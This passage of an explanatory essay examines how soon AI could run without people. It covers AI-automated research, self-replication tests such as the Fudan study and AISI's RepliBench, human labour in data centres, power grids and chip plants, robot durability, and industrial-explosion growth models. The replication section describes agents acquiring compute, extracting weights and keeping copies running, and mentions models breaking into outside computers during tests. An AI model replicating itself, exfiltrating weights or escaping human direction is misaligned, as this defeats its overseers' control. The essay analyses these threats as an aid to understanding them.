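With *a* = 0.26, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. It would go 10 times as fast only if *a* reached 0.9. So the last few jobs to be automated matter most, as they do in factories. The calculation isn't a strict limit, because AI can also do research that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

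Some independent evidence also suggests slower progress than the companies' figures do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and companies have since released stronger models. But the result fits OpenAI's restriction to "well-defined" tasks, since open-ended research also requires deciding what would count as a convincing answer.

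More code doesn't necessarily lead to more useful software either. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if agents ran experiments faster than people could work out which were worth following up.

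### Tests of autonomous replication

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software to run it. Anyone with access to the file can easily copy it. Autonomous replication is harder because an AI agent has to obtain computing power and run copies of itself without human help. The weights of the most capable commercial models are on the companies' servers, and agents built on those models normally can't access them.

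In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models could replicate themselves. They gave each model software tools, told it to make a copy of itself, and counted a trial as successful if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. With ten trials each, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81% for Llama and from 55% to almost 100% for Qwen.

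The experiment tested whether a model could carry out a long technical task and fix problems along the way. But the researchers had already supplied the computer and the weights, and both models are free to download. The agents didn't have to earn money, get past any security or stop anyone from switching off the copy. The "red line" in the title therefore implies more than the experiment tested. The experiment resembles the Cornell cube tower, which copied itself without human direction after people had put every cube within reach.

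*RepliBench* (April 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divided the problem into more parts. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. AISI tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 families, or in 9 if only the hardest version of each task counted. The models could rent cloud servers and get weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

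Those success rates allow ten attempts at each task and count it as solved if any attempt works. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 50% when *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is only about 6.7%. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for a task an agent can repeat unnoticed, such as debugging a program, but they are less realistic where one failure would alert a bank or a security team.

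AISI also tested the parts separately, often in simplified settings, whereas a real agent would have to complete them all in sequence. If replication took six steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all six less than 5% of the time. Retries would help, but active defenders would make the steps harder. AISI concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, although they could do many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

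In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. It still considered replication under real-world conditions unlikely to succeed. That judgement may already be out of date, because it predates the models of 2026, some of which have broken into outside computers during tests. But to replicate, an agent that broke into a computer would also need suitable chips, a copy of its weights and some way to keep its access once people started looking for it.

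An agent that managed all this would have escaped much of its human direction, but it would still depend on human labour. At the failure rate from Meta's cluster, a copy running on eight GPUs would be interrupted about every 260 days. It could restart on another server, much as Kubernetes restarts a web shop, as long as technicians kept replacing broken servers.

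## What would machines still need people for, and for how long?

A technician can replace a broken server only if somebody has made a new one. The most valuable part of an AI server is its chips, and tracing one back from the data centre to the mine shows how much AI still depends on people. Machines already do a large share of the routine work along the way, but people do most of the building and repair and handle unexpected problems. Cotra's and Lee's central estimates of how long this will last are at least 40 years apart.

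### The data centre

By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Each draws about 1,000 watts at full load. A finished data centre needs few staff for its size, but building one takes a lot of skilled labour. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from a Washington think tank, allows about 5 person-years of work per megawatt for the data centre, 6 for the power stations that supply it and 0.05 for the transmission lines. For a site of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, this gives

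labour = 1,000 × (5 + 6 + 0.05) = 11,050 person-years

or about 5,500 people working for two years. Electricians alone spend some 1,800 hours on each megawatt of data centre. CSIS expects the US to need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers for AI by 2030, depending on how long the boom lasts. Robots do very little of this work, probably because a building site changes every day and the next cable rarely runs where the last one did.

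### A power grid with nobody at work

Nobody has tested how long a large power grid would run without staff. The most detailed public estimate comes from a question-and-answer column about zombies. Una, in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, draws on months spent in power-station control rooms, and on conversations with other experts, to guess how long each kind of plant in the US and Canada would last if everyone left at once:

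| Type of plant | Likely time unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours in many cases | A serious alarm every 1–3 hours, or empty coal bunkers |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Any event that requires an operator to respond |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

The grid as a whole would probably fail before most of its plants did. When one plant shuts down, the voltage drops on nearby lines, and protective devices may then disconnect more of the network. In August 2003, a fairly minor series of events shut down more than 265 power plants in the US and Canada within a few hours, even though their operators were all at work. Una guessed that an abandoned grid would have scattered blackouts within 4–6 hours and that most of both countries would be dark within 24 hours. National Geographic's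 *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gives fossil-fuel plants 24 hours at most, but doesn't explain the figure.

These estimates are old. Coal supplied 51% of American electricity when Una wrote, and now supplies less than a fifth. Wind and solar power have grown a great deal since then, but this may not keep the power on much longer, because most solar farms are designed to switch off when the grid around them fails. A microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels, batteries and automatic controls, should last much longer. National Geographic suggests that one could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years.

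The 24-hour figure also assumes the control rooms are empty. An AI system could in principle watch the screens and answer most of the alarms, leaving fuel and wear as the main limits. Una considers a similar case, a slower disaster in which a few operators remain and have time to prepare. Coal plants typically have 45–60 days of fuel on site. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more before refuelling, which takes many specialists, and hydroelectric plants could continue until an essential part broke. Software alone might therefore keep part of the grid running for months, although coal plants would still need someone to drive the bulldozers that push coal onto the conveyor.

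### How automated is a chip plant?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. It prints them on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which travel between machines on overhead tracks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs* describes the track network at the company's Arizona plant, which is known as the "silver highway". A similar system at a plant where TSMC packages finished chips is more than 32 kilometres long, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Opens Advanced Backend Packaging Fab for AI and HPC Products*.

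TSMC says that automating the packing and unpacking of wafers saves 13 million manual tasks a year. It also reports that robots and conveyors at one plant removed 95% of the weight that warehouse staff used to move by hand. Both figures measure only the handling of materials, so they don't show how much of the plant's total work machines do.

TSMC still had 90,557 staff at the end of 2025, including 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, who are presumably mostly engineers. The number of technicians had risen by 2% in a year and the number of professionals by 10%. Machines taking over routine work could explain the difference, but so could TSMC's expansion of its research.

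In American chip plants, technicians and operators run and maintain the production line, while scientists and engineers, who make up 39% of the workforce, refine the process and diagnose problems with it, according to Karsten and Koslosky (2026) in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*. *Semiconductor Fabs III* gives an example of this diagnosis. If tests show that transistors are switching on at the wrong voltage, the problem is probably in one thin insulating layer, which only one or two machines in the plant produce. Engineers then search those machines' sensor readings and maintenance records for the cause.

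Software could do much of that search. Opening the machine, replacing a part and realigning everything is harder to automate. An executive at the chip-packaging company Amkor says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry* that even a chip factory with nobody on the production floor may still need people to oversee the control systems and maintain the equipment.

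### Lithography machines, wafers and quartz

The most complex machine in a leading chip plant uses extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus. It weighs about 165 tons, and according to Epoch AI, only one company makes it, ASML in the Netherlands. ASML has 44,027 employees, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, yet the machine's mirrors come from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

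Still other companies make the wafers by melting very pure silicon in a crucible, slowly pulling out a single large crystal, and slicing it. Much of the high-purity quartz for the crucibles comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines had to stop work when Hurricane Helene hit in September 2024. Driverless trucks could do some of the hauling in a quartz mine. But even Rio Tinto's far larger iron ore mine, which uses driverless trucks, needs hundreds of workers, and a small mine has less to gain from automation.

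There seem to be no published figures on how many of the people who make wafers or mine quartz work for the AI industry.

### Robot hands

AI would need robot bodies to take over this work, and Lee doubts that they will be good enough any time soon. He points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who led the conversation, summarises a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Engineers don't yet have sensors that could record everything a human hand feels, so robots lack the data needed to learn dexterity from people. A video of someone tightening a nut, for example, doesn't show how hard their fingers press or when they feel the thread catch.

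Collier also gives the usual reply, that a robot doesn't need to sense things the way a person does. Driverless cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, as she believes was true of driverless cars. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) offers some support for this, mentioning that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers.

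Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. So poor hands alone seem unlikely to delay self-sufficiency by decades. But someone would have to refit existing equipment, including in old substations and mines built for human fingers.

Brooks has also warned that the way humanoids balance makes their falls dangerous to people nearby. This matters now because robots would have to work alongside people for years before they could replace them, though it wouldn't be a problem for an AI population with no people around.

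### Durability and repair

Lee puts more weight on durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Cotra asks whether he would accept a forecast based on production figures if everybody agreed the robots were good enough and their number was doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably as production grows, but says you can't tell from this whether a robot's elbow will wear out after a week.

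The elbow makes a useful test case. Many robot elbows contain a type of reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière put world output of this type at about 2 million a year. If every robot needed a new one each week, then

replacements per year = 52 × number of robots

A thousand robots would use 52,000 a year, or less than 3% of the world's output. A million would use 52 million, or 26 times the world's output, even if no new robots were built. This fits Lee's view that AI could tolerate robots that kept breaking down if it needed only a thousand of them.

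There is too little evidence to say how quickly durability will improve. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months. But they say most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, and such robots don't have to survive years of hard work. Durability looks like an ordinary engineering problem that gets easier once many robots are in use and breaking down. Solving it takes time because the only sure way to confirm that a joint lasts ten years is to run it for ten years, although engineers can speed up some kinds of wear in tests.

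### Knowledge that nobody has written down

If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. People would lack the workers' tacit knowledge, meaning skills that aren't written down, such as knowing which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

TSMC seems to agree that people learn such things mostly by doing them. Its training scheme is based on 70% experience, 20% feedback and guidance, and 10% formal education. Karsten and Koslosky cite a US government survey in which chip companies reported that engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of specialised training. That is far less than decades, but those engineers can learn from experienced colleagues, and there would be no such colleagues in Lee's thought experiment.

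The problem extends beyond chips to construction. CSIS describes how workers learn to recognise hazards by watching older colleagues, many of whom will retire as the AI building boom peaks.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge well before any such disaster, because automating the Taiwanese expert's job is profitable. Cotra's second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it could pick up the job from textbooks and trial and error, even if it did the job badly at first. The first reply looks stronger for chip plants, which already record their machines' behaviour in great detail. TSMC's staff also registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, so they are writing a lot down, though nobody knows how much they have left out.

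Lee wonders how profitable automating chip plants would be. Most of the routine work is probably automated already, so he asks whether a plant would run much faster without people. Collier and Cotra answer that the gain would come from opening more plants. There is some evidence that a lack of workers is limiting new plants in the US. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* cites forecasts of a shortage of up to 157,000 workers by 2030, and Karsten and Koslosky mention reports that projects in Arizona and Ohio were delayed by a lack of skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters. The shortage gives companies a strong reason to automate, but some of the jobs they are struggling to fill are among the hardest for robots to do.

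### The last 1% is all over the world

Lee's most persuasive argument is about geography. Even if robots did 99% of the work in every industry, he says, people would have to be on hand for the rest. His examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck.

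Covering one post around the clock takes about four people, since a week has 168 hours and

168 / 40 = 4.2

If 5,000 people worked 40-hour weeks, they could staff about 1,200 posts around the clock, far fewer than the world has mines, power stations and chemical plants. They could cover more if some faults could wait. Air Products already has operators who each look after several gas plants from home. But a technician who makes repairs in person, even one who could cover every copper mine in northern Chile, couldn't also fix a broken cable in Taiwan.

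Companies also have less incentive to automate such scattered jobs, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. She compares them with language models, which learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at around the same time because companies trained them on a broad range of text. If one robot could learn nearly any physical job, nobody would need to develop a separate machine for each small mine.

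Lee expects companies to keep choosing specialised robots, as factories have so far, because a fixed arm is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and one person can carry parts to it. Companies would choose Cotra's general-purpose robot only if it cost less than both the fixed arm and the person who helps it. In a world without people, though, cost would matter less than whether the robots could do the job. Lee's argument is therefore stronger as a reason companies might not deploy general-purpose robots than as evidence that nobody could build them.

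### Ten years or fifty?

In her January post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. They agree on more than these numbers suggest, since Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Their main differences are these:

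| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| What holds robots back? | Mostly their brains | Mostly their bodies, especially wear and repair |
| How long from having the technology to using it everywhere? | A couple of years at most within the AI industry | 10–20 years after the first good prototype |
| How many robots would AI need? | Millions | 100 million to a billion |
| Could AI get there without humanoids? | Yes, perhaps quickly | Perhaps, but it might take decades |

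If both the AI and a good robot body were ready in ten years, AI would become self-sufficient about 12 years from now with Cotra's deployment delay, and 20–30 years from now with Lee's. So the difference in delay accounts for less than half of the gap between their forecasts. Most of the rest must come from Lee's doubt that anyone will build a durable enough robot in the next few decades.

The number of robots matters too. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly make 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, it would take a year or less to supply the millions Cotra has in mind, and ten years to make 100 million. Reaching 100 million would take less time if production kept growing, perhaps much less if robots helped build the factories.

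Cotra's forecast also includes a route without humanoids, in which highly intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that such an AI could start from the robots and DNA laboratories people have already built. AI Impacts says that AI today depends on power plants that people run and parts that people make, so it would not survive killing everyone now. These claims are compatible, because AI Impacts starts from something like present society, while the book's website assumes a superintelligence with time to prepare. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a solution. He compares the human body to a bird, which nobody can yet build even though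 aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways.

Ten years seems too short to automate the whole chain. Cotra's couple of years of delay is believable for companies that design chips and run data centres, which are automating as fast as they can, but less so for mines and power grids, whose owners expect their equipment to last decades. However, Lee bases his caution on delivery robots and driverless cars, which human engineers developed at human speed. If AI takes over much of the engineering, those examples will become a worse guide to how fast automation spreads.

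Cotra says she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee says he would bring his forecast forward if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots rose quickly, even if they weren't very good.

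### How many people does AI need?

AI might need only a few people long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, based on the society of cameras and earpieces that she and Lee discuss. It would be reached when a thousand people without special training were enough to keep an AI population going. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. Cotra clarifies that she means a few thousand people alongside millions of robots, but Lee still thinks that is too few because there are so many scattered jobs.

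She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If the true figure were 30 million and machines took over 99% of the work, the rest would still occupy 300,000 people. Machines would have to take over 99.99% to reduce that to 3,000. The number of people needed also matters for safety, because a few thousand would be much easier to coerce or win over than tens of millions.

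Nobody has measured the number, and no attempt at a count appears to have come out since the conversation. One difficulty is deciding whom to include. TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people. Karsten and Koslosky cite an estimate that each job in the American chip industry supports another 5.7 in the wider economy. Applying that to both companies gives

135,000 × (1 + 5.7) ≈ 900,000

This leaves out the memory makers, the power stations and the builders. The 5.7 figure is also a poor guide to what AI needs, because it includes jobs that depend on chip workers spending their wages and leaves out suppliers abroad. Getting to tens of millions would probably mean including much of the economy behind them, such as the farmers who feed the miners. Collier raises this problem when she says she finds it hard to separate the AI supply chain from everything else.

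Most of these workers don't support only AI. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, including chips for phones and cars. Counting all of its staff would overstate how many workers AI needs, but counting only a fraction equal to AI's share of sales could understate it, since a plant can't run with a third of its maintenance crew.

The size of the AI population is just as unclear. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* shows that dividing the text GPT-5 processes in a day by the amount a person processes gives 80 million "digital workers", but warns that this treats every word fragment as equally valuable. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 are running at any moment. The two figures differ by a factor of 400, so a ratio of people to AI systems would mean little without an agreed definition of what counts as one AI system.

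A head count also doesn't show how much depends on each person. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead asks how far output would fall if every person left. She argues that it would fall by 100% in every major industry today. She defines "adequacy" as the point when machines can first produce anything without people, "parity" as the point when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" as the point when output would rise if the people left. Adequacy in making chips, power and robots would be close to her self-sufficiency milestone.

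It might be more practical to count people by how soon their absence would affect AI. If Una is right, most of the North American grid would fail within a day of its operators leaving, but AI could run for years on its existing chips without the people who build chip plants. There are few operators compared with the builders, miners and engineers in the supply chain, and answering alarms is much easier to automate than laying cable. The number of people AI needs to keep running for a week could therefore fall quickly while the number it needs for a decade hardly changed.

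## How fast could an industry that builds itself grow?

Nobody has shown that AI and robots could do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and power supply, including the scattered repairs that Lee expects to need people for decades. But some researchers conclude that, with such automation, industry could double in size about once a year, whereas today's economy takes decades. They call this an industrial explosion.

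### Why workers limit output

A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains very little from an eleventh lathe, because nobody is free to run it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a shortage of workers limits whole economies in the same way. People consume about four-fifths of economic output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out machines and buildings. Building many more factories would achieve little without workers to staff them.

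In the simplest model of a factory,

output = the smaller of (what its machines can handle) and (what its workers can handle)

If the owner doubles the machines but can't find more workers, output stays the same. Robots that could do the workers' jobs would remove the labor limit, because factories could make them along with the machines. One year's output could then become the next year's machines and workforce, and growth would compound as in the plan for the lunar factory.

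Economists' models give similar results. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research. Automating research as well would raise it further, but automating research alone might not be enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether growth could become about ten times as fast, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. One reason they give for thinking it could is that an AI workforce could expand very quickly. Another is increasing returns to scale. Doubling the workers and machines would double output, and if some of the new workers did research, output would more than double.

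### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI monitors them through cameras and microphones and instructs them on how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive, better management might triple output, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce by joining it.

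In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the machines that make the parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the number of robots would double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

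They reach this estimate in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about $0.48 of value for every dollar of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that capital. Running factories day and night and managing them better could shorten that to a year or less. The second method, which they trust less, starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months if the factories already existed. Allowing for new factories raises the figure to one or two years, and replacing expensive human engineers and managers with AI lowers it to about one.

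In the third stage, very small machines build things atom by atom, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But fruit flies eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, so they have low closure. Some algae start from water, air and minerals and still double within a day, but they can only build more algae.

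Between the second and third stages, growth would have to speed up enormously. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before better technology doubles its growth rate. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and so on:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

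Mathematically, the number of robots becomes infinite after six years, so the pattern has to break down at some point. Just before the six-year mark, after 18 doublings, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots as at the start, and the number would be doubling in less than a week. The estimate relies on how costs have fallen in industries such as chemicals and energy as total production grew. Those industries grew far more slowly, and their engineers may have needed the time as much as the extra production to work out improvements.

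### One dollar of machines

Binder's calculation needs no new technology except the AI and robots that replace the workers. It's easiest to follow with an economy that has only one kind of good, a machine that makes more machines. Suppose that $1 of machines produces $0.90 of new machines a year after paying for materials, and that $0.10 of machines wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate is

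*g* = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 per year

and the doubling time is

ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / 0.80 = 0.87 years

or about ten months. If the owners consume half of the $0.80 and reinvest the other half, *g* falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to about 21 months.

These formulas leave out wages. In a real economy, wages would take a large part of the $0.90, but the harder limit is that there would soon be too few people to operate the new machines.

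### Four hundred industries

In a real economy, many kinds of production have to grow together, since a machine factory can't double its output unless the steelworks does too. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

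*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's technical series on the subject, uses American tables for 2017 that cover 398 industries. It adds figures for the buildings and equipment each industry needs and for how quickly they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and buildings 2–4%. The total also includes public roads, water systems and power plants, which private industry needs in order to run.

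If nobody consumes anything, each good has to satisfy

yearly output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn capital + *g* × amount in the capital stock

There is one such equation for every good, and *g* has to be the same in all of them. In matrix form,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials it uses, *D* its wear and *B* its capital. The solution gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. John von Neumann first published this model of growth in German in 1937, about a decade before his work on machines that copy themselves.

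The solution also shows what the economy would have to make. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots make up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%. Most services and consumer goods disappear, because they don't help to build anything.

If labour is free and plants keep their current hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year. Running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, raises it to 0.85. Running every machine every hour of the week would give 1.38, which Binder treats as a theoretical maximum. He expects a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

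The increase from 0.61 to 1.38 implies that machines running nonstop would produce roughly twice as much as they do now. To raise output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, AI-directed workers would also need to get about five times as much from every hour of machine time, or use many more machines.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. A coarser version of the calculation, with current hours and free labour, gives rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of about 21 and 12 months. It gives higher rates for Britain and Ireland, but Binder sets these aside because of problems with the data.

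### Robots, computing and delays

Robots and computers are not free, so Binder adds their cost. He assumes a price of $30,000 for a robot body at car-factory volumes. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people who earn $30 an hour,

payback time = 30,000 / (30 × 8,760) = 0.11 years

or about six weeks. This assumes that the robot keeps working. If its joints wore out after six weeks, as Lee fears they might, it would only just repay its cost.

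The robots also need computing power, as do the AI systems that do the office work. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. The estimate implies that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers. Including these costs lowers growth at emergency hours only from 0.85 to 0.79.

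If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing, growth falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder's table shows this drop of about 40%, although he writes that tenfold costs would not affect growth significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing AI needs spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times the central estimate, a $425,000 server would replace only one or two workers, and growth would be much slower until computing became cheaper.

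Wear has less effect on the results. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the theoretical maximum about 0.09 lower.

Construction delays matter more, because the economy has to pay now for factories that will open when it is larger. In the one-good example, the growth rate becomes the solution of

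*g* × e^(*g* × delay) = 0.80

With a delay of half a year, *g* is about 0.59 and the doubling time rises from 10 months to 14. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. An average of six months would fit a building that takes a year to put up, since workers install the last materials just before it opens. Most factories now take one to two years to build. If the average delays were half a year for equipment and two years for buildings, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

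The table gives doubling times in months, converted from Binder's revised growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, no delays | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Doubled capital needs in mining and fuel extraction | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
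| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people reinvest somewhat more than half of what they could. If they expected war or disaster, they might prefer to consume more now. Binder expects competition to make them reinvest more. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything it could and the other only half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

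He also thinks the true rates are probably higher, because companies chose their 2017 production methods to suit human workers and their wages. A factory without people doesn't need offices, for example. But the model assumes complete closure, meaning that the economy makes everything it uses. A Dutch lithography machine in an American chip plant counts as machinery that American firms could make by their usual methods, even if none of them knows how to build one.

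### Ore, oil and electricity

Growing industries use up the best mines first. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital stock would take about that much again. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times today's size would need twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, and one ten times the size would need 3.3 times as much. By then the ore would be about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms are trapped inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extraction might take 100–1,000 times as much energy.

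Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one, but it weighs half as much. Iron, which matters far more to an economy full of machinery, is so abundant that producing ten times as much would add little to its cost per tonne.

Oil is a bigger problem. With present technology, companies could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy twice today's size, and running the economy in the meantime, would take 700–1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500–3,500 billion, more than companies could recover. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

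He therefore calculates what would happen if industry ran entirely on electricity, using projected costs for 2030 and emergency hours but no construction delays:

| Power supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-heavy mix | 0.79 | 11 |
| Same, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 |

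The earlier table doubles mining's capital needs to account for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. That adjustment looks too small, since it lowers the growth rate only to 0.70, whereas full electrification lowers it to 0.45–0.50. If the same construction delays apply to the electric economy, its doubling time is about 19–21 months before subtracting any consumption. Binder does say in his article that avoiding fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. Even that may be optimistic for solar power, because four hours of battery storage can't cover a winter night, and the model leaves out extra transmission lines and backup plants.

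### Starting from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has far too few machine-tool makers and far too many shops to grow that fast, so Binder also models the transition. His model starts when AI can do every job, and a planner divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity.

The first doubling would be slow because machinery makers would have to expand before they could equip anyone else. Investors would bid against each other for the machines. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might even hire more people. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, partly because power plants need so much capital, and two more years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

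So the calculation gives growth closer to a fourfold increase in six years than to a doubling every year from the start. That would still be far faster than any large national economy has grown. Rapid doubling would come later, when most industrial capacity is used to build more industry.

### Robots and gears today

Robot production is still tiny compared with what Binder's transition would need. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 570,000 robot arms, according to Denain and Rivière. Production of arms takes about eight years to double, far longer than production of humanoids, probably because arms already have an established market.

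The parts in shortest supply are high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. A simple humanoid needs about six of one type, of which the world makes 3 million a year, and four of the type common in elbows, of which it makes 2 million. This gives

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 and 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000

Either type of reducer would therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the 2025 figure, even if no other machines used these gears. A robot with skilful hands could need three or more times as many reducers, since each hand of Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 motorised parts. Torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, while cameras, bearings and batteries are already plentiful.

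Factories can expand the supply of gear reducers. These must be precise to within micrometres, but unlike chips, they don't need to be made in a clean room. Denain and Rivière think that output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

The robots also need factories to assemble them. A company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months in China, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more, unless the company converts an existing car plant. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

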